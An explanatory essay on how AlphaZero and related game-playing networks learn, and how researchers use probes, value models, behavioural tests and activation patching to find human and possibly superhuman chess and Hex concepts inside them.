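# Superhuman concepts learned by AlphaZero and other game-playing systems

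## How AlphaZero learns and what counts as a concept inside it

AlphaZero is a computer program that the company DeepMind introduced in 2017 to play chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). It learned each game by playing against itself, starting from random moves. DeepMind gave it the rules but no human games, and within a day of training it had passed the best human players and beaten a leading program in each game. AlphaZero's knowledge of chess beyond the rules did not come from people, so it is a useful case for studying whether a system can learn to represent, and act on, ideas that its overseers (the people or weaker AI systems that check what it does) lack.

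Chess suits the question because players have written down what they know about it for centuries and because playing strength is easy to measure. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked inside the program for ideas that human players already had. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that grandmasters did not have and tried to teach them those ideas. Both studies depend on how AlphaZero chooses a move from a board position and on what counts as a concept.

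### From the board to a move

AlphaZero has two parts, a neural network and a search procedure. The network is a long chain of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and AlphaZero learns by adjusting them.

The network receives a chess position as a stack of 119 grids, each 8×8. Twelve grids show where the pieces stand, one for each kind of piece on each side, with a 1 on every square that kind of piece occupies and a 0 everywhere else. Two more record whether the position has occurred before. The stack holds these fourteen grids for the current position and the seven before it, which makes 112. The last seven grids record the side to move, the castling rights, the number of moves played and the count towards the fifty-move draw.

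AlphaZero's input grids don't mark exposed kings or weak pawns, so if the network uses anything like king safety, it had to learn to compute it from the grids. Programmers gave older chess programs such features directly. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced AlphaZero, describes how Stockfish, the champion program of 2016, judged a position. Stockfish's programmers wrote a list of features such as king safety, mobility and pawn structure and gave each a weight, and the program added up the weighted features.

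It does this in 20 steps, called residual blocks. Each block computes a correction from the previous block's numbers and adds it to them. In symbols, z(d+1) = z(d) + f(z(d)), where z(d) is the set of numbers after block d and f is the function that computes the correction. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), the longer preprint of the 2022 study, reports 256 numbers for every square of the board, or 16,384 after each block. The numbers after a block are that layer's activations for the position being processed.

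After the last block, the network splits into two output heads. The policy head gives a probability for every legal move. The value head estimates how the game will end for the side to move, as a number between −1 and 1. Both heads take the same 16,384 activations as input, so anything the network has computed about a position can affect the outputs only if those activations encode it.

Before each move, AlphaZero looks ahead using Monte Carlo tree search (tree search from here on) rather than simply playing the move the policy head rates most probable. The search runs many short simulations, each of which starts at the current position and follows one path through a tree of possible continuations. At every position, it favors moves that few earlier simulations have tried, that the policy head rates as probable, and that have led to good values so far. The network evaluates the new position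 at the end of the path, and the search adds the result to the running average of every move on that path. During training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move. Moves that keep leading to good positions get most of the visits. Each move's share of the visits becomes its new probability, and these probabilities are usually better than the policy head's.

The search is selective. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero examined about 80 thousand chess positions a second where Stockfish examined 70 million.

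### Training on wins, draws and losses

Self-play means that AlphaZero chooses the moves for both sides, using the search each time. When a game ends, the rules give its result: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win. Every position from the game then becomes a training example with two targets, the search's move probabilities and the final result. The training procedure changes the parameters a little so as to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from those targets:

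loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the game's result and v the value head's estimate of it. The search gave move a the probability π(a), the policy head gave it p(a), and the sum runs over all moves. The last term discourages large parameters θ. (In this formula z is a single result. Elsewhere the same letter stands for activations, following the papers.)

If the value head gave a position a value of 0.3 and the side to move went on to win, the first term is (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49, and the update raises the estimate. Suppose the policy head gave one move a probability of 0.40, and 600 of the 800 simulations went through it. The search then gives that move a probability of 600/800 = 0.75, and the update moves the policy head's 0.40 towards that value. The network learns to predict immediately what the search took 800 simulations to produce. The improved network then guides the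 search in the next games, which are slightly better, and the process repeats.

Silver and colleagues trained AlphaZero for 700,000 updates of 4,096 positions each. For chess, this took nine hours and 44 million games on more than 5,000 specialised chips. McGrath and colleagues trained their own copies for a million updates and saved the network after every thousand. These saved versions, called checkpoints, let researchers see when a concept appeared during training.

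The only outcome AlphaZero trains on is whether a game ends in a win, draw or loss. Its training targets for moves come from the search, but the search uses only the rules and the network's own estimates, and the value estimates are trained to predict game results. McGrath and colleagues point out that nothing in the training objective promotes human-like play or human-like activations. The objective also doesn't reward having any particular concept. If king safety appears in the network, the most likely reason is that it helped to predict who wins or what the search will choose, but it could also be a by-product of some other computation.

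DeepMind used the same AlphaZero design for chess, shogi and Go, but trained a separate network for each game. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well. Finding a concept in the chess network therefore shows something about that network, and possibly about chess.

In a match of 100 games against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. For finer comparisons, chess uses the Elo scale. A player with a lead of D points has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half. A 75-point lead gives an expected score of about 0.61, and the official table of the international chess federation, FIDE (2023), lists 0.60.

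The search for new concepts starts from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagree about the best move. The preprint of *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) wrongly states in a footnote that 75 points correspond to an expected score of 0.68. That score requires a lead of about 130 points, so the two versions were closer in strength than the footnote suggests.

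### What counts as a concept

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as a function that takes a position and returns a number. The ordinary sense of the word, something like an idea, is too vague to look for in a list of 16,384 numbers. Their simplest example is the bishop pair, a function that returns 1 if the side to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Other concepts return a whole number, such as the difference in pawns, or a continuous score, such as mobility. To score mobility, a programmer writes a formula for how freely one side's pieces can move compared with the other's.

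The thin definition lets a computer calculate a concept's value for a hundred thousand positions and leaves nothing to dispute. But someone has to write the function first, and nobody can do that for an idea no one has had.

Schut and colleagues wanted the second sort, so they begin by defining a concept as a "unit of knowledge" that is useful for some task and minimal, meaning that everything irrelevant has been removed. They test for both by checking whether the concept can be taught to another player, human or machine, who then does better on problems that call for it. They also include concepts that show only over a sequence of positions, which they call dynamic. In the preprint's example, a single moment is enough to see that a car is on the highway, but not that it is accelerating.

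The two definitions are compatible enough to combine into one working definition. A concept is a property of a position or sequence of positions that is useful for choosing moves and can be written as a function of the input or of the network's activations.

In these studies, a layer represents a concept, roughly, when a simple calculation on the layer's activations gives the concept's value. The presence of the information isn't enough, because the input grids already contain everything about the bishop pair, and no later layer can add information about the position that the input lacks. The blocks can, however, rearrange the information so that it becomes easy to use. McGrath and colleagues draw a comparison with an encrypted image, which contains exactly as much information as the original but is far harder to make sense of.

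### Concepts as directions

The simple calculation is nearly always a weighted sum. The activations are treated as a vector, an ordered list of numbers that marks a point in a space with one dimension per number. A second vector of the same length holds a weight for each activation. The concept's score for a board position is the inner product of the two vectors, which is calculated by multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results.

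For example, suppose a layer has three activations instead of 16,384, and the weights for the bishop pair are (1, −0.5, 0).

| Position | Bishop pair | Activations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | (2, 0, 1) | 2 − 0 + 0 = 2 |
| B | no | (0, 2, 1) | 0 − 1 + 0 = −1 |
| C | yes | (3, 2, 5) | 3 − 1 + 0 = 2 |

Positions A and C have the same score even though their activations are quite different. The step from A to C is (1, 2, 4), which is at right angles to the weight vector, and only movement along the weight vector changes the score. A concept is a direction in activation space in the sense that the further a position's activations lie in that direction, the more of the concept the position has.

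If people can already label a concept, researchers find the weights by fitting them to labelled positions. The fitted model is called a probe, and McGrath and colleagues used probes to find when human chess concepts appeared during training. Researchers have to find the direction another way when a concept has no labels.

The idea that concepts lie along directions is an assumption, because nothing in the training loop requires it. Suppose a layer had just two activations, and a concept was present when exactly one of them was 1 and absent when both were 0 or both were 1. Together the two activations determine whether the concept is present, but no threshold on a weighted sum of them can identify it. If (1, 0) and (0, 1) each score above some threshold, and (0, 0), which always scores zero, does not, then (1, 1) scores above it as well. A probe that relies on a weighted sum would therefore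 miss the concept, although a slightly more complicated function would find it.

Schut and colleagues call linearity a strong assumption and accept that they may overlook concepts that are not represented linearly. They defend it by pointing out that linear methods have recovered a wide range of complex concepts from many kinds of network. This is a fair defence of the concepts found, but linear methods could still miss others, so a failed search for a direction is weak evidence that the network lacks the concept.

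### What machines represent and people do not

Schut and colleagues describe the gap between people and machines with two sets. H, the set of what people represent, contains their concepts, their knowledge and the abilities that rest on them. M contains the same for the machine.

The overlap, M ∩ H, contains the concepts that both the machine and people represent. Silver and colleagues found early signs of it in AlphaZero's play, because the program discovered each of the twelve most popular human openings by itself during training. H − M contains the concepts only people have, such as an opponent's nervousness, which AlphaZero's input does not include. Machine-only concepts, M − H, are those the machine represents and people do not.

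This notation is a simplification. H varies from person to person, since an idea that is new to a club player may be routine for a world champion, which is one reason Schut and colleagues worked with grandmasters. H also changes over time, because a concept that is successfully taught moves into the overlap. A concept may also be hard to recognise as new, because any description of it has to use words that people already have.

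Their standard example of M − H is move 37, which AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, played in the second game of its match against the champion Lee Sedol. The move astonished Lee and the commentators, but it is harder to tell whether it shows a new concept. A program can come to play better than any human in three ways, and a single brilliant move could come from any of them.

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, won by calculation, looking at vastly more positions than a person can. It judged those positions using only human concepts, in the form of features that experts had written for it.

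A program may also make better use than people do of concepts they already have. Strong players know that material and king safety matter, but they still misjudge how much material king safety is worth. Schut and colleagues suspect that much of the difference between AlphaZero and grandmasters comes from how they use such shared concepts. People acquire habits about which concepts matter in which kinds of position, while AlphaZero formed its own links between concepts and positions.

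The last possibility is a fully new concept, meaning a property of positions that the program uses to choose moves but that no human player has identified.

Schut and colleagues set calculation aside and use "superhuman knowledge" for both new concepts and better weighing of familiar ones. That is reasonable for teaching chess, since a grandmaster gains from either. The distinction matters more to someone overseeing an AI. A better weighing of material against king safety could be explained in terms the overseer already has, but the overseer would lack the terms for a new concept. The argument that an AI could have goals its overseers cannot represent depends on the AI having new concepts.

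We can't tell from AlphaZero's results which of the three is at work. AlphaZero searches 80,000 positions a second, which is few for a chess program but far more than any person can manage, and when McGrath and colleagues describe it as superhuman, they mean the network together with the search. Evidence for concepts that only machines have has to come from the network's activations, and researchers must first test any method for reading those on concepts whose right answers people already know.

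## When human chess concepts appear during training

McGrath and colleagues carried out that test in the founding study of concepts inside AlphaZero, which came out as a preprint in November 2021 and in a journal a year later. They chose concepts long known to chess players and measured how well a linear probe could read each one from the network's activations at each layer and training checkpoint. They found that the network comes to represent many human concepts, and that many of these start to appear at about the same time, about 32,000 steps into a million-step training run.

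Other researchers had already found human concepts in image classifiers and language models. But those networks learn from pictures and text made by people, so the concepts could have come from the data. AlphaZero was trained on no human games, so it must have learned any human concepts by playing.

### Fitting a probe to each concept

McGrath and colleagues took some of their concepts from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, which contains formulas for things like king safety and mobility. They chose version 8 so that they could relate their results to *Game Changer* (2019), Sadler and Regan's book about AlphaZero's chess. They also programmed 116 concepts of their own. Some are yes-or-no questions about the board, such as whether the side to move is in check, can capture the opponent's queen, or has a pawn stuck in front of its king because moving the pawn would expose the king to attack.

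They drew 100,000 games at random from ChessBase, a large archive of human games, computed the concepts and the network's activations for every position, and removed duplicates. For each concept that takes a range of values, they fitted the probe on 100,000 of these positions, tuned it on another 30,000, and calculated its final score on a further 30,000. For yes-or-no concepts, they used equal numbers of positive and negative examples, because otherwise a probe for a rare concept could score well by always predicting no. This left less data for rare concepts, but always at least 50,363 training positions.

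Because people played these games, the scores measure how well the network represents a concept in positions that people reach. The positions in AlphaZero's own games may be rather different.

For a concept c and a layer d, the fitting procedure looks for the weights w that minimise

average of [g(z(d)) − c(z(0))]² + λ Σ|w(i)|

Here z(0) is the input, so c(z(0)) is the right answer for a position. The probe's prediction, g(z(d)), depends only on the activations after block d. For a concept with a range of values, g is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. For a yes-or-no concept, the probe passes this sum through a function that converts it to a number between 0 and 1.

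The first term is the average squared error. The second adds up the sizes of all the weights and multiplies the total by λ, which sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. This form of penalty pushes many weights to exactly zero, which makes the probe sparse, meaning that it predicts from relatively few activations. Because a layer has 16,384 activations, a probe without the penalty could fit accidents of its training positions and fail on new ones. McGrath and colleagues chose λ by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that worked best on positions outside the fitting set. They kept the network's own parameters fixed throughout.

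They then scored each probe on the test positions. For concepts with a range of values they used the coefficient of determination, r²:

r² = 1 − Σ(c − g)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

The top sum is the probe's squared error. The bottom sum is the squared error from always guessing the average value c̄. Suppose a concept has the values 0, 2 and 4 in three positions, and the probe predicts 0.5, 2 and 3.5. The probe's squared errors add up to 0.5, while guessing 2 every time gives 8, so r² is 1 − 0.5/8, or about 0.94. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0. For yes-or-no concepts, the score is the share of correct answers, rescaled so that 50% correct scores 0.

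A probe could score highly even if the network had learned nothing. The difference in the number of pawns, for instance, is the sum of one input grid minus the sum of another, so a linear probe can compute it directly from the input. McGrath and colleagues therefore also fitted probes to the raw input and to the network before training, when its parameters were random. Even a random network turns the input's 7,616 numbers into 16,384 others, which could by chance make some concepts easier for a probe to read.

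The third control replaced the concept values with random labels, and these probes scored zero everywhere. The result is reassuring, but the test is easy to pass because nothing can predict labels that are random for each new position. It would mainly catch procedural mistakes, such as test positions slipping into the training set. The first two controls matter more because they separate what the network learned from what was easy to read anyway.

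### Reading a what-when-where plot

McGrath and colleagues fitted a separate probe for every combination of concept, layer and checkpoint, then plotted each concept's scores in a single chart. They call it a what-when-where plot because it shows what concept the network computes, when in training it learned to do so, and where in the network the computation happens.

In the plot, training steps run along one axis, layers run along the other, and the height at each point is the probe's score. Two edges of the plot serve as controls. At layer zero, the probe receives only the input, and at step zero, it is applied to an untrained network. If scores are uniformly low along both edges and rise somewhere in between, the network has learned to compute something that makes the concept easier to read. If the score is already high at layer zero, a high score in later layers is weak evidence of what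 the network has learned.

The plot's height, r², is also proportional to a quantity from information theory called predictive V-information. This is the amount of information about a concept that can be extracted from a layer using a restricted set of methods, in this case weighted sums. A rise in the plot therefore means that weighted sums can extract more information about the concept from the layer.

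In many of the plots, the score is low for the raw input and the untrained network, and it often stays low at every layer until about 32,000 training steps. After that, it rises steeply through the first layers and levels off, typically by the tenth of the twenty blocks. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network finishes computing these concepts in fairly early blocks. The later blocks must be either choosing between moves or computing features that were not among the concepts tested.

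Stockfish's total score for a position is a good example because it combines all the separate terms. McGrath and colleagues report in their preprint that, from 64,000 training steps onwards, a probe can predict this score with an r² above 0.75 after ten layers. A weighted sum of AlphaZero's activations thus removes more than three quarters of the squared error left by always guessing the average score. Stockfish's programmers had refined their formula over years, and AlphaZero never had access to it.

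For mate threats, by contrast, the probe's score keeps rising through the whole network and doesn't level off halfway. A mate threat means the opponent could give checkmate in one move, so detecting one requires looking ahead to the opponent's next move. McGrath and colleagues take the rising score as a sign that the later layers continue to compute threats, and that the network does at least a little planning by itself, before the tree search begins.

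In the preprint, some concepts about pawns have low linear-probe scores at every layer and every checkpoint. AlphaZero may still have learned these concepts, because a linear probe can miss a concept that the network has.

### The positions the probe got most wrong

McGrath and colleagues also examined the worst 0.05% of errors made by the probe for Stockfish's total score at its most accurate point, layer 10 after a million steps. In 12 of these positions, the probe's score was more favourable to White than Stockfish's. In all 12, White could take Black's queen as part of an exchange.

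Stockfish's formula counts the queen because it is still on the board. The probe's score is closer to what the position will be worth a move or two later. McGrath and colleagues suggest that this difference comes from how the two programs search. When Stockfish reaches a position in the middle of an exchange, it keeps searching until the exchange is over, so its formula doesn't need to account for the coming captures. AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through an exchange and use the network's value for that position. That value would often be badly wrong if the network didn't take the coming capture into account.

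This is a hypothesis based on a handful of extreme cases, but it shows why a probe's errors are worth examining. In these positions, the network seems to have information that Stockfish's formula leaves out, so an r² below 1 may not mean that the network has a poor version of the human concept.

### Which concepts go into the evaluation

A network could represent a concept and make no use of it. To get closer to AlphaZero's judgement of a position, McGrath and colleagues fitted a second kind of model, which tries to predict the value head's estimate from a short list of human concepts:

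v̂ = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

Each c is the value of one concept, each w is its weight, and b is a constant. The function tanh maps the sum to a value between −1 and 1, as the last step of the value head does. McGrath and colleagues repeated the fit at successive checkpoints to track how the weights changed.

They began with material, the pieces each side has left. The concepts were the differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, and they used only positions where at least one difference wasn't zero. Dividing each weight by the weight of a pawn gives the piece's value in pawns. For example, if the fit gave a pawn 0.2 and a rook 1.0, a rook would be worth five pawns, and the model would predict a value of tanh(0.2) ≈ 0.20 for being a pawn ahead and tanh(1.0) ≈ 0.76 for being a rook ahead.

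Beginners learn that a knight or a bishop is worth about three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine. After 128,000 training steps, AlphaZero's piece values had come close to these. McGrath and colleagues averaged over three separate training runs, so the result doesn't depend on a single run.

They then used six of Stockfish's broader terms: material, space (roughly, the room a side has behind its pawns), mobility, king safety, threats, and imbalance, which adjusts the material count for particular combinations of pieces. Before fitting, they divided each term by its standard deviation to make the weights comparable.

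Material and space came first, with weights that were statistically significant after only 2,000 steps. The weights for king safety, threats and mobility became significant only after 8,000 steps and stayed small until about 32,000, when their what-when-where plots also begin to rise sharply. The preprint gives a later date for material, 16,000 steps, than the journal version, but the order is the same. Imbalance received a small weight at 32,000 steps, which soon fell back to almost nothing.

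It makes sense that the network learns about material before king safety and mobility. A player who is a queen ahead usually wins, even when both players are terrible, so a network that trains on results can learn the value of material from almost random games. King safety is harder to learn from those games because an exposed king leads to a loss only if the opponent knows how to attack it. McGrath and colleagues similarly expect a player to appreciate mobility only after learning what the pieces are worth.

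The concept values in this model come from Stockfish's formulas, not from AlphaZero's activations. A large weight for king safety means that AlphaZero's estimates rise and fall with Stockfish's king safety score when the other five terms stay the same. But the network could be using a related property that isn't among the six terms.

### Why some concepts fade in the later layers

Probe accuracy usually rises and then levels off, but for threats, material and imbalance it is highest in early layers and lower in later ones. For material, this decline appears after about 100,000 training steps, when AlphaZero is already strong.

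One explanation is that the network drops information it no longer needs. A later block can remove information by adding its opposite. Imbalance fits this explanation, because a probe can find it in early layers but not in the last one. McGrath and colleagues note that this is what one would expect if imbalance had no direct part in the evaluation, since both output heads read only the last layer. The value model also gave imbalance almost no weight.

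The other explanation is that AlphaZero's version of a concept moves away from Stockfish's. McGrath and colleagues say that as AlphaZero gets stronger, its representation of threats first becomes more like Stockfish's formula and then less like it. Stockfish scores threats with a fairly simple rule about which pieces are under attack. Such a rule is a good approximation for a weak player, but a strong player may well outgrow it.

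Disuse is a weaker explanation for material, because material predicts the value head's estimate so well. It seems more likely that the late layers combine material with other information about the position, for example by counting a rook for less when it has nowhere to move. The network would then still encode which side has more pieces, but not Stockfish's material score as a separate quantity that a linear probe can find. I'm inferring this from the two results together, and the probes don't test it directly.

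The distinction matters for the search for new concepts. The late layers may hold little to discover if they only discard information that is no longer needed, but they are the place to look if they replace human concepts with better ones. Later work has found more evidence of such drift in deep layers. McGrath and colleagues made a first attempt to find new concepts with non-negative matrix factorisation, which needs no list of concepts. It breaks a layer's activations down into a small number of recurring patterns that add up to roughly the original. They could interpret several of these patterns, but most of those in the later layers remained unexplained.

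### Opening moves

Opening moves allow a more direct comparison with people than probes and value models, which depend on formulas that somebody wrote. Databases record centuries of human opening moves, and McGrath and colleagues compared these with the probabilities that the policy head assigned at each checkpoint, before any search.

White has 20 legal first moves, and an untrained AlphaZero gives them all about the same probability. This hardly changes for the first 25,000 training steps. Then, within about 30,000 steps, two moves become dominant: advancing the king's pawn two squares (1. e4) and the queen's pawn two squares (1. d4). The rise of 1. e4 takes only 10,000 steps, or 1% of the training run.

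Over the same period, the combined probability of Black's four classical pawn replies to 1. e4 (c5, c6, e5 and e6) rose from 20%, as expected for 4 moves out of 20, to 80%. After 1. e4 e5, AlphaZero briefly favoured both 2. d4 and developing the king's knight, then settled on the knight.

Most of this happened between 25,000 and 60,000 steps, when many concepts also became readable. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network could recognise good openings once it had the right concepts. The timing fits, but a general improvement in the network could also explain both changes. McGrath and colleagues compare the speed of the change with the sudden jumps that other researchers have seen in language models during training.

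To measure how varied the choice of first move is, they used entropy:

H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

Here p(a) is the probability of move a, and the result is in bits. Twenty equally likely moves give log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits, and a player who always opens the same way has an entropy of zero. Over a million steps, AlphaZero's entropy fell from 4.32 bits to an average of 2.86 across the three runs in the preprint by McGrath and colleagues, about as much variety as seven equally likely moves. The runs ended at 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 bits.

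In human history, by contrast, first moves became more varied. In recorded games from 1400 to 1800, nearly everyone played 1. e4, and the first move has an entropy of only 0.33 bits, the same as if 94% of players chose one move and 6% another. By the end of the twentieth century, the entropy among top players had reached 1.87 bits.

The comparison shows that AlphaZero didn't repeat the history of human openings, but the opposing trends are weaker evidence than they seem that humans and AlphaZero learn chess in opposite ways. McGrath and colleagues describe two paths to mastery, though they also say that the reason is unclear. The human records mostly come from relatively expert players and combine the habits of many people, whereas AlphaZero's record follows a single player and includes its time as a beginner. AlphaZero's entropy also started at the highest value that 20 moves allow, so it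 could only fall.

Separate training runs didn't always agree with each other either. The Ruy Lopez is one of the oldest openings in chess. Each side advances its king's pawn and brings out a knight, and White then moves a bishop to b5, where it attacks Black's knight. Black has two main replies. One is 3… a6, which uses a pawn to challenge the bishop. The other is 3… Nf6, the Berlin defence, which experts long considered slightly worse until Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007 and a co-author of the study, made it popular. Many players now regard the two as equally good. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting parameters and looked at the policy head after a million steps:

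| Training run | 3… Nf6 (Berlin) | 3… a6 | 3… Bc5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 5.5% | 89.2% | 0.7% |
| Run 2 | 92.8% | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| Run 3 | 88.9% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| Run 4 | 7.7% | 85.8% | 1.3% |

Two runs strongly prefer one move and two the other. McGrath and colleagues think this supports the view that neither move is clearly better. If so, a run probably comes to favour one early, more or less by chance, and then keeps playing it. A strong preference in one network may be an accident of its training, which anyone trying to learn new chess ideas from AlphaZero has to allow for.

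### Kramnik's comparison of checkpoints

McGrath and colleagues also had checkpoints from 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 steps of one training run play each other, with 100 games for each neighbouring pair. Kramnik studied the games and described how the play changed between checkpoints, before he had seen the study's other results.

The version trained for 32,000 steps won all 100 games against the version trained for 16,000. Kramnik thought the earlier version had only a crude idea of what the pieces are worth, so it misjudged material in complicated positions, made bad exchanges and lost because it fell behind in material. He thought the later version had a solid grasp of material and exploited these mistakes.

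The 64,000-step version won 79 games against the 32,000-step version, drew 20 and lost one. Kramnik thought the main difference was in king safety, especially when the two sides had different pieces. The weaker version underestimated its opponent's attacks and overestimated its own. It also failed to recognize when the stronger version was giving up material for a long-term advantage. He added that the stronger version seemed somewhat better at everything.

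King safety came up again in the last pairing. The 128,000-step version was much better at predicting which attacks would work. It sometimes accepted material its opponent sacrificed for an attack, defended well, and won with the extra pieces. Kramnik saw less of a difference in quiet positions and endgames. The journal article gives the score as 52 wins, 20 draws and 8 losses, which adds up to only 80 games, so the tally contains a mistake.

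Kramnik's order matches the one in the value model, with material first and king safety later. He hadn't seen the value model, so the agreement is some evidence for that order. But he was one expert looking at one training run, and a chess player comparing a weak program with a stronger one would probably think of material and king safety anyway.

### What a probe score leaves open

Chess is unusually well suited to a method that needs a formula for every concept, because programmers have been writing such formulas for decades. *Linkpost Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, a short commentary on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, called the study a significant improvement in interpretability for systems of this kind. It also raised the worry that the approach will be hard to extend to fuzzier domains, where nobody can reliably write the formulas.

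McGrath and colleagues acknowledge in their preprint that there is no value of r² at which even a known concept counts as present. A score of 0.75 could come from a network that has exactly the human concept but stores part of it in a form the probe can't read, or from one that has a slightly different concept, perhaps a better one. Comparisons are safer than absolute scores. If the score for mobility is near zero at 16,000 steps and high at 64,000, the network has changed in some way related to mobility.

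A probe can also score well by detecting a different concept that correlates with the one being tested. Suppose a layer encoded only how many enemy pieces are close to the king. Kings with many enemy pieces nearby tend to be in danger, so a probe for king safety would score well above zero on that layer, even though the network had no concept of king safety beyond this count. The controls wouldn't rule this out, because the count might be hard to read from the raw input and from a random network, and the probe would still fail on random labels. One would have to test the probe on positions where the count is a poor guide to king safety, such as those where a king has many enemy pieces nearby but is well defended.

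The probes show only that a layer's activations correlate with a concept. They don't show that AlphaZero uses the concept to choose its moves, as McGrath and colleagues acknowledge. The value model has the same limitation. To test whether AlphaZero uses a concept, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the move changes.

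## Whether networks use the concepts that probes find

An early block might compute mobility only as a by-product of working out which squares each piece can reach. A probe for mobility would then score well, even though erasing the mobility total would not change the network's moves. Researchers have used three methods beyond probing to find out which concepts affect a system's choices.

| Method | What researchers do | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
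|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Predict the concept from a layer's activations | The layer carries the information in readable form | Whether anything uses it |
| Behavioural test | Build positions that only the right response wins | The system can do what the concept requires | How it finds the move |
| Intervention | Change some activations and watch the output | Those activations affect the move | Whether they mean what the researcher thinks |
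| Decomposition | Split the activations into many small features, then name and test them | Some parts of the computation match human concepts | What the unnamed features are |

### Positions that only the right response wins

*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) brought behavioural tests to AlphaZero's design, using a program that another researcher had trained to play Hex on a 9×9 board. In Hex, two players take turns filling hexagonal cells. Black tries to connect the top and bottom edges with an unbroken chain, and White tries to connect the left and right edges. The tests covered nine concepts from guides for human players.

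The simplest pattern is the bridge, in which two black pieces don't touch but have the same two empty cells between them. If White plays in one of these cells, Black can connect the pieces by playing in the other. The pieces are effectively connected, so a Black player who sees this can play elsewhere until White takes one of those cells.

To test for the bridge, Lovering and colleagues placed one at random on an empty board and connected one of its two pieces to each of Black's edges, so that the bridge was the only gap in Black's chain. They then ran white pieces from White's edges up to the same gap and added random pieces to make the position legal. When White plays at A, Black wins by answering at B. If Black plays anywhere else, White takes B and wins.

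The position has to be this tight because AlphaZero's training rewards winning but not winning quickly. In one endgame that Black had already won, the program took more moves than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations. A program that ignores a bridge in a loose position may have another way to win.

By the end of training, the program passed the tests for all seven concepts that call for a particular move. It did worse on the two that call for avoiding a move. One of these concerns dead cells, which are empty cells that can't affect the result whoever fills them. The program still filled dead cells in about a quarter of the tests. Probes also detected these two concepts less accurately. A wasted move does no harm when the game is already won, so a concept that matters to people may be of little use to a program with a slightly different objective.

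Lovering and colleagues ran the behavioural tests and fitted probes at 21 checkpoints. With search, the program started to pass the tests about halfway through training, and the policy head alone started to pass them later. Results on the behavioural tests also began to improve before probe accuracy did, although both levelled off near the end. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the program first finds a concept through search, and that the network learns it later while learning to predict the search's choices.

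"Discovers" may be too strong a word for what the search does. In these positions, the wrong move loses on the opponent's next turn, so a search that looks two moves ahead can find the right reply without any concept of a bridge. The results fit a simpler explanation, in which the search calculates the answer each time and the network gradually learns the concept from those examples, as a pattern that replaces the calculation.

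The probes detected a bridge best in the final layers when completing it would win the game at once, and in the middle layers when it was useful but not yet decisive. Lovering and colleagues suggest that decisive concepts are detected best in later layers either because they feed directly into the choice of move or because recognising them requires information from the whole board and therefore more layers.

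A stricter control than random labels for these probes moved every cell of the board to a new place, using the same rearrangement for every board. This keeps all the information but destroys the shapes that matter in Hex. Each concept's score was then the original probe's accuracy minus that of a probe trained on the scrambled boards. Two concepts that occur along the edges lost most of their score, because they have so few possible arrangements that a probe can pick them out even after scrambling.

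Passing a behavioural test doesn't show that the program has the concept. Lovering and colleagues point out that the opponent is about to complete a chain in all their test positions, so a program that only followed the rule "block the chain" would pass every test. The pass rates differ somewhat between concepts, which suggests that the particular shape matters too. They didn't alter the network's activations, so their results don't show whether the information their probes detect affects the program's moves.

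### Swapping activations between two positions

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) did alter them in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They worked with Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's approach and is the strongest chess program built around a neural network. Their version uses a transformer, the type of network behind language models. Leela keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares, as a language model does for each piece of a text. Components called attention heads carry information between squares. Researchers can therefore examine what the network stores on a given square and which heads move it.

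Jenner and colleagues used only Leela's policy head, without the tree search, so any looking ahead had to happen inside the network. In one of their puzzles, White gives up a knight on g6 with check. Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. They count each player's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third. The network might choose the knight move because it represents the rook's later arrival on h4, or only because it has learned that knight checks of this sort tend to work.

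Their main tool, activation patching, tells the two apart by transplanting activations from one position into another:

1. Run the network on the puzzle and record the probability of the right move.
2. Change one detail of the board, such as the place of a single piece, so that the right move no longer works. Run the network on this altered board and save its activations.
3. Run the network on the original puzzle again, but at one layer replace the activations of one square with those saved from the altered board. Let the remaining layers continue as usual.
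4. Measure how far the probability of the right move falls.

If the probability falls a lot, the replaced activations held information that the network needed. What kind of information the test detects depends on the altered board. Jenner and colleagues generated a few hundred small changes to each board and kept those that ruined the right move for Leela but hardly affected the output of a much weaker network. The test would therefore miss a crude rule of thumb that both networks share.

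They measured the fall in log odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], where p is the probability of the right move. Replacing the activations on the third move's destination, h4 in the example, lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average at layer 10, a drop that would take a move's probability from 50% to 13%. When they excluded the altered square and the destinations of the first and third moves, replacing the activations on the most influential remaining square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55.

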